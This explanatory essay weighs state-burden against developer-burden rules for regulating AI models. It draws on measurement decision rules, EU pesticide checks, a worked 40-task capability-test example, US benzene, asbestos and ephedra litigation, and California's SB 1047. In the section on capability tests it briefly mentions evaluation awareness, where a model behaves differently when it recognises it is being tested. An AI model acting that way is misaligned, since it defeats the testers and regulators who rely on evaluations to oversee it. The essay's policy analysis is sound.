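# The case for making regulators prove that an AI model is dangerous

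## Who bears the doubt when a model is tested

Under a state-burden rule, an AI model stays lawful unless the regulator shows that it exceeds a danger threshold, a stated level of capability or risk above which the law allows restrictions. Under a developer-burden rule, nobody may release a model until its developer has shown that it falls below the threshold or that the safeguards around it are adequate. The choice between the rules matters mainly when a test result is unclear, because the doubt then counts against the regulator under the first rule and against the developer under the second.

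Supporters of putting the burden of proof on regulators give four main arguments. The first is that due process requires a government that wants to take a product off the market to show its grounds and let the owner answer them. The second is that a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless, so no developer could prove it safe in all of them. The third is that the worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, and a law that lets hypothetical harms block a product could block almost anything (the opposite policy is called permissionless innovation). The fourth is that regulators lack the staff and expertise to judge every model, so they should step in only where they can make a case against one.

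Most of these supporters are arguing about whether the law should by default let a company release a model without first getting permission. Few of them discuss measurement uncertainty, so how their position applies to a borderline test result has to be inferred, and some of them might not accept the inference.

### Capability tests and decision rules

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and counts how many it completes. The tester mainly wants to know how often the model would succeed at tasks of that kind in general, including the thousands not in the test. A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and the same set might too if run again, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

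Other doubts don't depend on the number of tasks. Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Success on the test tasks may also be a poor predictor of harm in the world. Measurement doubt is the uncertainty that remains after testing about whether the model is above or below the threshold.

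Someone has to decide beforehand how uncertainty will count when a score is turned into a pass or a fail. Metrologists, who study measurement, have long had to do this for machine parts and grocery scales. Their general guide on the subject is JCGM 106, by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. It appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The committee calls such an advance commitment a decision rule.

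The simplest decision rule is to accept anything that reads inside the limit. Metrologists call this "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes, and for a reading right at the limit the chance of a mistake is about 50%. An inspector can reduce one kind of mistake by moving the pass mark away from the limit, and the gap between the two is called a guard band. Moving the pass mark inside the limit lets fewer bad items through, while moving it outside rejects fewer good ones. For a measurement of given quality, reducing one risk increases the other. For AI models, the risks are a missed hazard (leaving unrestricted a model that is in fact above the threshold) and a false alarm (restricting one that is below it). The committee treated the choice between them as a business or policy decision, outside the scope of its guide.

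ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which engineers usually cite as ISO 14253-1, sets a firmer default for inspecting machined parts. Measurement uncertainty counts against the party verifying that a part meets or fails its specification, unless supplier and customer have agreed otherwise. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2023, and India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023).

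Suppose a drawing allows a shaft to be at most 10 mm thick, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm. The default confidence is 95%, which for normally distributed errors means a guard band of 1.65 times the standard uncertainty, or 0.0165 mm. A supplier therefore needs a reading of 9.9835 mm or less to prove that the shaft conforms, while a customer needs 10.0165 mm or more to prove that it doesn't. The standard calls the range between those readings the uncertainty zone, because neither side can prove its case there. A shaft that measures within this zone fails if the supplier is verifying it and passes if the customer is.

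Under ISO 14253-1, whoever makes a claim about a product's conformity bears the doubt, whether that is the supplier claiming it conforms or the customer claiming it doesn't. The principle leaves open which of them must make a claim before the product goes on sale, though suppliers of machined parts customarily send proof of conformity with the goods. The state-burden and developer-burden rules disagree on this point, so neither side of the AI debate can cite the standard as authority for its position, although the standard does establish what follows from each choice.

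In engineering, the party that has to prove something also makes the measurement, in-house or through a hired laboratory. It has a reason to measure well, because a smaller uncertainty makes its case easier. This may not hold in AI testing, where a regulator might have to prove danger from tests that the developer runs, and so couldn't improve its own evidence by measuring better.

OIML's guide applies only partly to AI models. It is for items with a single measurable property, defined closely enough to have essentially one true value, and it assumes that the measurer has already corrected for known systematic effects. A shaft's thickness is such a property, but it is much less clear that a model has one true success rate regardless of who prompts it and with which tools. And if a test's results are consistently too low, a guard band sized for random error won't correct them.

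### How the EU checks food for pesticides

Public authorities already apply guard bands in the seller's favour on a large scale. EU law sets a maximum pesticide residue level for each kind of food. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, makes principles from the EU reference laboratories' existing guidance binding. Enforcement authorities must subtract the measurement uncertainty from the laboratory's reading and compare the result with the limit.

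The default uncertainty is 50%, or 20% for copper. It is a percentage of the reading, not of the limit, so the margin is wider than it sounds. In the regulation's example, the limit is 1 and the laboratory reads 2.2. Subtracting half of 2.2 leaves 1.1, which is still above the limit, so the food fails. A reading of 1.9 would leave 0.95, and the food would pass. Under these defaults, a food is non-compliant only if the reading is more than twice the limit, or more than 1.25 times the limit for copper.

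Deductions of this kind change many outcomes. *Pesticide residues in food*, a summary by the European Food Safety Authority, covers 9,842 samples that national authorities took in 2024 for the EU-wide programme. Of these, 2.4% measured above the limit, but only 1.2% were non-compliant once the authorities had allowed for uncertainty, so half of the readings over the limit led to no finding of a breach. Some of that food very probably was over the limit. The EU accepts those misses so that it can be sure "beyond reasonable doubt", in the regulation's words, about the cases it pursues.

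Pesticide authorities may deduct less for measurement uncertainty when a residue is high enough for a consumer's estimated short-term intake to exceed the acute reference dose, the safety limit for brief exposure. They can use the laboratory's own smaller uncertainty, a lower level of confidence, or both. So even where the state bears the doubt, how much it bears can depend on how harmful a missed violation would be. Anyone who proposes pesticide control as a pattern for AI would have to say whether a model that might help someone build a weapon should be treated as an ordinary case or an acute one.

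The European Commission took the 50% figure from long-term data on comparative tests between EU laboratories, and a laboratory must show that its own uncertainty is no larger. AI capability testing has no comparably established basis for such a figure.

### Twenty-four tasks out of forty

Suppose a hypothetical law restricts any model whose true success rate on a certain class of tasks is above 50%. Testers draw 40 independent tasks from the class, and a hypothetical model solves 24 of them, or 60%. In the introduction to another of its standards on conformity testing, ISO (2003) calls it common practice to handle such cases with elements of statistical hypothesis testing. Testers using this method assume the opposite of what they want to show, then calculate how surprising the result would be if that assumption were true.

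A regulator who wants to show that the model exceeds the threshold therefore assumes that its true rate is exactly 50%. Such a model would solve 24 or more tasks by luck about 13% of the time, 25 or more 7.7% of the time, and 26 or more 4.0% of the time. To meet the conventional 5% level, the regulator needs the model to solve at least 26. The odds are symmetrical around 20, so a developer who wants to show compliance needs it to solve 14 or fewer.

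The guard-band method for machine parts gives the same numbers. For a model at the threshold, the standard uncertainty of the count is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.16 tasks. Multiplying by 1.65 gives 5.2, so the band around 20 runs from 14.8 to 25.2. The nearest whole scores outside it are 14 and 26.

| Tasks solved (of 40) | State-burden rule | Developer-burden rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | No restriction | Release allowed |
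| 15 to 25 | No restriction | No release without adequate safeguards |
| 26 to 40 | Restriction possible | No release without adequate safeguards |

When a model's test result is from 15 to 25, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model with 24 falls in that range, so nobody can show whether it is over or under the threshold.

How often this produces the wrong result depends on the model's true success rate. If that rate is 60%, the model reaches 26 successes only about 32% of the time, so the regulator fails to prove a true claim roughly two times in three. With 160 tasks instead of 40, the regulator needs 91 successes, and the same model reaches that score about 81% of the time. With 40 tasks, the true rate would have to be about 70% to give the regulator the same chance.

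Developers can fairly complain that a developer-burden rule would often hold back models that are below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 40% is below it, but on a 40-task test that model scores 14 or fewer only about 32% of the time. The rule would therefore hold it back about two times in three unless its safeguards were adequate. Critics of developer-burden rules sometimes warn that a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban, and these figures partly support them for models near the threshold and tests this small.

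More tasks would help in both cases, but someone has to write, run and pay for them. Under a state-burden rule, the developer of a model at 60% has no reason to want the other 120 tasks. If that developer also sets the size of the test, it in effect chooses whether the regulator's chance of success is 32% or 81%. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for the state-burden rule, and it arises from random error even if nobody cheats.

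The independence of the tasks also matters, because a large benchmark can give a regulator very little evidence if its tasks are near-copies of each other. Suppose that the 40 tasks are really ten groups of four near-copies, and that the model solves either all or none of the tasks in each group. The test then gives only ten independent results. The regulator needs the model to solve at least nine of the ten groups, and a model with a true success rate of 60% does that about 5% of the time.

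### What "burden of proof" covers

"Burden of proof" can mean several things, and a law can settle each separately. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. A law could place these burdens on different parties by requiring a developer to run 160 tasks and hand over every result, while leaving the regulator to convince a court that the results show danger. That would still be a state-burden rule, and none of the four arguments obviously rules it out, though the capacity argument would bear on whether the regulator could use the results.

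The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be, and it determines how often the burden of persuasion matters. The 5% level in the example is demanding. A common standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", and the regulator would meet it for the model with 24 successes. If every true rate was equally likely before the test, the probability that this model's true rate is above 50% is about 89%. The regulator would win with 21 or more successes and the developer with 19 or fewer, so the burden of persuasion would decide only a tie at 20. Courts don't reason in quite this way, so the comparison is rough. But an advocate who puts the burden on the state and accepts the civil standard has given up most of the protection that the 15-to-25 range would have offered.

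Two examples in OIML's guide show how the standard can depend on what happens next. Police may have to defend a speeding ticket in court, so the first example requires 99.9% confidence. With a radar whose relative uncertainty is 2%, they would issue tickets only from about 107 km/h where the limit is 100. In the second, a laboratory screens for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid that the law bans as a growth promoter in food animals. A suspect sample only goes on to a confirmation test, so the example uses 95% confidence. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37. An AI regulator held to the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a false alarm as the traffic police would need 31 of the 40 tasks.

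The last element is the event that permits action, which may be an injury, an official finding, a judge's order, or a product's arrival at the border. This is separate from who bears the doubt. EFSA describes how officials hold certain imported foods until the laboratory has reported, so the importer bears the delay. The allowance for uncertainty still works in the importer's favour. Of 39,433 such samples in 2024, about 5.5% read above the limit but 3.6% counted as non-compliant, and the authorities kept out the non-compliant batches. A comparable AI law could make every developer wait for a test and still require the regulator to prove its case from the result, though much of the argument about AI licensing treats these as a single issue.

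### Three forms of the state-burden rule

State-burden rules are best distinguished by the event that permits action. The most permissive form is liability after harm. Anyone may release a model, and the developer is held liable only if someone is injured and persuades a court that the developer is responsible. The claimant will often be a private person, so "state burden" is a loose label here, but the model stays lawful in the meantime. Before an injury, even a test score of 40 out of 40 doesn't permit action, though test results can later serve as evidence of what the developer knew. Liability doesn't require forecasting harm, which appeals to people who find the forecasts speculative. It works badly where the harm is too large for any company to compensate or can't be traced to a particular model.

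A court order on proof of imminent danger lets the state act before anyone is hurt, if it can convince a judge both that the model is dangerous and that the harm is close. Capability tests bear only on the danger, because they can show what a model does when asked but not whether anyone is about to ask. Going from 40 tasks to 160 would therefore help the state less than one would expect from the arithmetic alone. To show that the harm is close, the state would also need evidence about actual users, or an incident already under way.

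The 40-task example best fits the remaining form, an agency finding of danger. The agency gathers evidence, normally hears the developer, and determines that the model exceeds the threshold. The restriction follows from that finding, and the developer can usually challenge it in court. The agency doesn't have to wait for an injury or show that danger is imminent, but it bears any doubt about the measurement. If the model succeeds on 24 tasks, the agency cannot make the finding at the 5% level but can make it under a "more likely than not" standard. The result for the same model and test can therefore depend on the standard of proof in the statute and on how closely judges check the agency's numbers. An agency has a much easier task if it may act on a reasonable reading of incomplete science than if it must first quantify the risk.

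## Benzene, asbestos and ephedra

American health agencies have worked for decades under rules that put the burden of proof on the government, and courts have often had to decide whether an agency had proved enough. Three of the best-known disputes concern benzene in factory air, asbestos in pipes and brakes, and ephedra in diet pills. The agencies eventually restricted all three, between seven and 35 years after they first tried.

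### Benzene

Benzene is an industrial chemical and a component of petrol, and heavy exposure to it can cause leukaemia. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, allowed workplace air to contain an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) of benzene over an eight-hour day. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. The oil industry's trade association sued, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. It was a plurality opinion, meaning fewer than half of the justices signed all of it.

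Under its general policy on carcinogens, OSHA had assumed that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and had set the limit at the lowest level that industry could reach without serious financial damage. For employers, this worked like a developer-burden rule. OSHA never asked for comments on whether 10 ppm was dangerous, because the answer made no difference under its policy.

The evidence about exposures that low was thin. A study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, but the report that reached OSHA wrongly put exposures there at 0 to 15 ppm. OSHA later acknowledged that the study didn't show an effect below 25 ppm. That left a study by Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected. The three had apparently never worked with more than 2 to 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three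 or more deaths only about 0.1% of the time. But the three had probably handled other carcinogens too, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures, so Dow's researchers did not treat the result as proof.

OSHA argued that industry should bear the burden of proof, because otherwise the agency would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens read the statute as requiring OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk to health. The proponent of a rule normally bears the burden, he wrote, and Congress had reversed this in some laws on toxic substances but not in this one. He also pointed out that American workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and that OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs over any of them for little benefit.

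The plurality nevertheless left OSHA considerable discretion and did not require it to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. Stevens called a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water insignificant, but said that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, then tighten the limit if the results were bad.

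This differs from ISO's standard for machine parts, which counts measurement uncertainty against whoever makes the claim. OSHA had to make the claim, but could count much of the scientific doubt in its own favour. A regulator with the same latitude might restrict even an AI model that solved fewer than half of the tasks in the hypothetical 40-task test, if reputable researchers thought the testers' poor elicitation had lowered its score.

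OSHA might have been able to make its case with the industry's figures. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. Many of those workers were breathing much less than the 10 ppm limit allowed, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. But OSHA rejected the estimate instead of arguing that it showed a significant risk. Stevens took no position on what the evidence could have supported, but in his view OSHA "did not even attempt to carry its burden of proof".

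The defence of the state-burden rule is fairly strong here. By OSHA's figures, the 1 ppm limit would have cost industry about $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million more in the first year, while reducing exposure for 35,000 workers. In the part of the refining industry that made benzene, the first-year cost was about $82,000 for each of 300 workers. It seems reasonable to ask an agency that imposes such costs to estimate how large a danger it is removing. In 1987, after the ruling, OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm again, this time with a numerical estimate of the leukaemia risk at 10 ppm.

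But workers had waited more than nine years for the same limit. Unions sued over the delay, and in 1986 the D.C. Circuit said in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that benzene's significant health risks were undisputed.

### Asbestos

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had far more evidence against asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It started work on a rule in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In July 1989, EPA banned most asbestos products in three stages, the last in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives (148 if future lives were discounted as future costs were) and cost $450 million to $800 million.

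In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed EPA to act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The Act listed measures ranging from outright bans to milder ones such as warning labels. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) held that EPA had to start with the mildest measure and work upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each, and could justify a ban only by showing that no milder measure would give adequate protection.

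EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacture at all. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost.

Smith found other faults that any defender of the state-burden rule could fairly cite. EPA had declined to assess the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. By its own figures, banning asbestos-cement pipe would save about three lives over 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million each. The most likely replacement was PVC pipe, and EPA conceded that making it might pose as great a cancer risk to an individual. EPA's studies suggested that ingesting vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make PVC, could cause up to 260 cancer deaths over the same period. Brakes accounted for nearly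 three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent, but a study it had commissioned left it uncertain whether asbestos-free replacements would be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes.

EPA had also added important evidence after the hearings closed. These new exposure estimates, drawn from similar activities, raised the expected benefit from 120 discounted lives to 168, and for some gaskets they accounted for almost 80% of the benefit. The companies had no chance to comment on the estimates or cross-examine anyone about them. A due-process objection to this doesn't depend on how dangerous asbestos is.

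Doubts about measurement played very little part in the asbestos ruling. The companies argued that some types and lengths of fibre were less harmful than others, but Smith left EPA free to treat them all alike. He suggested he might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles if EPA had first ruled out milder measures. EPA had largely met its burden on the hazard, but it lost because it also had to justify choosing a ban and had not done so. An AI statute could make the regulator prove that a model is dangerous without also making it rule out every milder remedy.

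A small part of the ban survived. Smith allowed EPA to ban products that nobody was making or importing when it issued the rule. He also allowed it to ban uses that nobody had yet invented, although he accepted that EPA could hardly weigh their costs and benefits. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists the banned products as flooring felt, rollboard, and corrugated, commercial and specialty paper, along with any new uses. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old Act, and people long regarded the law as having no practical force.

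### The testing trap

EPA knew much less about most other chemicals. The vast majority of them, Rothschild writes, have never had a safety test.

The 1976 Act did not generally require manufacturers to test their chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA and hand over only the safety data it already had. EPA could require tests only by issuing a regulation, and it first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made it in large quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. For a chemical that didn't meet the second condition, EPA therefore needed evidence of risk before it could order tests to look for that risk.

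EPA had some ways around this trap. It could require tests if a chemical "may present" a risk, a lower standard than the "presents or will present" it needed for a ban, and high exposure could substitute for evidence of risk. But each testing requirement needed its own rulemaking, which could take years and end in court. The Act also gave manufacturers a reason not to run tests, because they had to report any substantial risk they discovered to EPA. The developer who prefers a 40-task test to a 160-task one has much the same incentive. An AI law would recreate the trap if it let the regulator demand capability tests only for models that it already had good reason to think dangerous.

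Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding a risk. It considers cost only when choosing a restriction, not when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. A company must also wait for EPA to make a finding on a new chemical's risk before manufacturing it, which moves new chemicals closer to a developer-burden rule. For chemicals already on the market, EPA must still establish an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them. The burden of persuasion for these chemicals therefore stays on the state, but EPA can much more easily put the burden of production on manufacturers.

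In March 2024 EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. Chlorine producers were the main remaining users, and the rule gives their plants five to 12 years to convert. Industry groups challenged the rule, again in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 EPA told the court it would reconsider the rule, and in July it dropped that plan. At that point the rule was in force and the court had not yet decided the challenge.

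### Ephedra

Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it widely in the 1980s and 1990s for weight loss and athletic performance. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies could sell supplements such as ephedra without proving that they were safe or effective. To take one off the market, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to prove that it presented "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people used it as the label recommended.

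The Tenth Circuit's *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach* (2006), the appeals court ruling that later decided the main dispute, recounts how FDA built its case. After numerous reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths, FDA proposed warning labels and dose limits in June 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that FDA hadn't been thorough and asked for more research. FDA withdrew part of the proposal in April 2000, according to the Department of Justice's 2007 Supreme Court brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*.

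Meanwhile, Metabolife, one of the largest sellers of ephedra, had been keeping records since May 1997 of calls in which customers described health problems. It had no legal duty to pass them on, and it repeatedly told FDA that it had never learned of any adverse events among its customers. In August 2002 the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating those statements, and Metabolife soon gave FDA thousands of records. GAO counted 14,684 that described at least one adverse event. FDA had received only 2,277 reports about all ephedra supplements since February 1993, although that was 15 times as many as for the next most reported herbal supplement.

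GAO classed 92 of the events in Metabolife's records as serious. California Healthline, in *Consumer Complaints About Safety of Ephedra Do Not Prove Health Risks*, listed them as 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths. The records were poor evidence, since in some cases the staff member had written down only one word. GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (2003) cautioned that such reports can signal a problem worth investigating but generally can't establish what caused it. Metabolife itself called its records anecdotal. They probably wouldn't have proved FDA's case in 2000, but FDA could have learned from them much earlier that the problem deserved a proper study.

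In February 2004 the FDA banned ephedra supplements at every dose. By then its evidence included more than 130,000 pages and about 19,000 reports of adverse events, with most of the reports apparently coming from Metabolife's files. The FDA weighed the risks against the benefits, and the only benefit it found good evidence for was modest, short-term weight loss. In one study it cited, ephedra accounted for 64% of all adverse reactions to herbs but 0.82% of herbal sales. Another found no link between ephedra and bleeding strokes, except possibly at higher doses.

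FDA had the most trouble proving harm at low doses. Manufacturers had no duty to run clinical trials, so few good ones existed, and FDA thought it unethical to sponsor any after so many reports of serious harm. The agency relied partly on Mario Inchiosa, a pharmacologist it had hired in 1999. Inchiosa started from a published study in which volunteers received infusions of epinephrine (adrenaline), a more potent relative of ephedrine. He adjusted for the difference in potency and concluded that 9 mg of ephedra's stimulants a day might be dangerous and that no dose could count as safe. He had widened his margins of error so that any mistake would be on the cautious side.

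Nutraceutical, a company whose product carried a recommended dose of 10 mg a day or less, sued. In April 2005, Judge Campbell (2005) ruled in its favor in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Crawford*, allowing low doses to stay on the market. She reasoned that weighing risks against benefits in effect made companies show that their products did some good, which Congress had not required. She also held that FDA needed affirmative evidence about low doses and that a hypothetical mathematical model was not enough. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Removes FDA Ban on Lower Doses of Ephedra* quotes her as saying that a statement that no one could determine a safe level was "simply not sufficient to meet the government's burden".

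In August 2006 the Tenth Circuit reversed her decision. It agreed that FDA bore the burden of proof and that the standard was "more likely than not". But it held that a risk is "unreasonable" when it outweighs the benefits, so a small risk can be unreasonable if the product does very little good. That left FDA with much less to prove about low doses. The judges also deferred to FDA's scientific judgment, as courts usually did in challenges to regulations, and noted that FDA had not relied on Inchiosa alone.

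The appeals judges did not object to the wide margins of error used by Inchiosa, FDA's expert. EU pesticide inspectors favour the seller when a measurement is uncertain, whereas Inchiosa favoured a finding of danger, and FDA still met its burden of proof. Campbell's reading of the law seems closer to what most advocates of putting the burden of proof on the state want. Inchiosa predicted that a 9 mg dose would measurably raise heart rate and blood pressure, but concluding that it would cause heart attacks takes further inference.

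The remaining challenges failed in 2007. In March the district court found that FDA had followed proper procedure, as FDA Law Blog reported in *U.S. District Court Rules on FDA Ephedra Rulemaking* (2007). In May the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its docket entry for *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2007). Ephedra was the first dietary supplement FDA had banned. In December 2006 Congress had also required supplement companies to report serious adverse events to FDA. That closed the gap Metabolife had used, but the government still had the burden of proving a supplement dangerous.

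### Burden of proof, costs and politics

OSHA lost the benzene case mainly because it had tried to put on industry a burden of proof that the statute put on OSHA. Justice Stevens left open the separate question of whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. Justice Powell would have required costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The following year, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without such a comparison.

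OSHA therefore had to prove significant risk but not that the benefits justified the costs, and it got its 1 ppm limit seven years after losing in court. EPA also had to weigh costs and rule out milder measures, and it didn't attempt another ban under the original 1976 Act. This suggests that the extra tests held up regulation for longer than the burden of proof did, though two agencies and two substances are limited evidence. That Act also required judges to review EPA's work more strictly than they reviewed the ephedra ban.

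A burden of proof can block a restriction even without a cost test. According to a brief by the Department of Justice, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor nevertheless found too little evidence that the oil mill dust posed a significant risk and that lower limits would substantially reduce it. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to gather the evidence needed to assess the risk accurately.

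Budgets and politics probably account for some of the delay. Stevens's opinion didn't require OSHA to take seven years. Smith sent the asbestos rule back to EPA with a description of the missing comparisons, and EPA could have made them if it had been willing to pay for the work and defend the result. FDA retreated from its 1997 ephedra proposal after industry opposition and a critical audit, before any court had ruled on it. A developer-burden rule wouldn't remove such pressures, because companies and politicians can also pressure an agency to approve a product.

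These three cases also make the state-burden rule look worse than a fair sample would. People remember them because benzene, asbestos and ephedra were harmful. When the rule deters an agency from restricting a safe product, there is usually no lawsuit and nobody hears about it. The ban on asbestos pipe is the closest example here of a mistaken restriction, since the replacement pipes might have killed more people.

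## SB 1047 and general-purpose models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that came close to putting the burden of proof on developers of the largest AI models. Legislators softened the bill over the next six months, and the August version would have required the state to prove much more in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. His reasons were partly a version of an argument critics often make against such bills, that nobody can certify a general-purpose tool as safe.

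### The positive safety determination

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others that performed about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might "come close to possessing" one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for changes people might make after training.

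A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a mass-casualty weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from crimes the model committed on its own, or comparably severe harm. The harm had to be much harder to cause without such a model, a comparison known as marginal risk. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (given it extra training) to bring it out, so a developer couldn't pass by making a weak effort at elicitation.

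The safety margin was a guard band of unspecified size, and the words "come close" made it stricter. If a true success rate of 40% counted as close in the 40-task example, a developer would need the model to succeed on at most 10 tasks instead of 14.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train and release its model. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, test it and put safeguards in place. It had to withhold the model only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and no official had to approve the release. A developer that made the determination before training sent its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and certified them under penalty of perjury.

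If the Attorney General sued, the state would normally have had the burden of persuasion, as plaintiffs usually do. But it would have had to prove only that the developer broke its duties, which could be much easier than proving the model dangerous. Suppose a developer had made the determination for a model that solved 24 of the 40 tasks. The Attorney General couldn't show at the 5% level that the model was above the threshold, but could argue from the score that no reasonable developer would have ruled that out. The uncertainty would then count against the developer, even though the state had the burden of persuasion.

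The bill still included the positive safety determination when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it that spring. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), it instead required developers to write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly committee also proposed removing the "limited duty exemption", which had replaced the determination, so that no covered developer could avoid the main duties.

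From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model. Of the versions described here, this came closest to licensing, though the committee said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". It also quoted a principle from TechEquity, an advocacy group, that the "burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers".

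### Enforcement before harm

The June version let the state seek large penalties from a developer even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, objected in a letter of 23 July and said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company argued that such "pre-harm enforcement" might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions.

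Anthropic proposed that developers publish safety plans and decide for themselves what to put in them. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

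Anthropic's proposal would have combined liability after harm with a narrow power to act against imminent danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting the state's powers this way, and liability works badly for harms as large as those in the bill. Its argument against prescriptive rules is stronger, because a legislature that wrote a particular test into law in 2024 might have chosen a bad one, which developers would have had to keep passing.

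Wiener accepted many of the proposals in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, under which a developer must act as a reasonable person would in its position. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division and removed the penalty of perjury.

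Both houses passed the amended bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August. It now required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" and barred them from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. To win in court, the state would normally have had to prove either a lack of care or an unreasonable risk. Developers also had to test a model before release, keep the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hire an auditor every year. The bill therefore put the burden of production largely on developers and the burden of persuasion on the state.

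Under this version, the Attorney General would have had a much harder time winning a case over the model with 24 successes. A developer that had tested it thoroughly and added sensible safeguards might have taken reasonable care even if the model's true success rate was 60%. Courts could also have compared the developer's work with its competitors'. That comparison wouldn't have been conclusive, but if every company ran 40 tasks, a judge might well have found that number reasonable.

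The amendments narrowed penalties more clearly than injunctions. In the February bill, the Attorney General could seek penalties for any violation, but a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill applied that condition to penalties for developers' safety violations and no longer stated it for injunctions. Calvin explained that California law already reserved injunctions for wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury.

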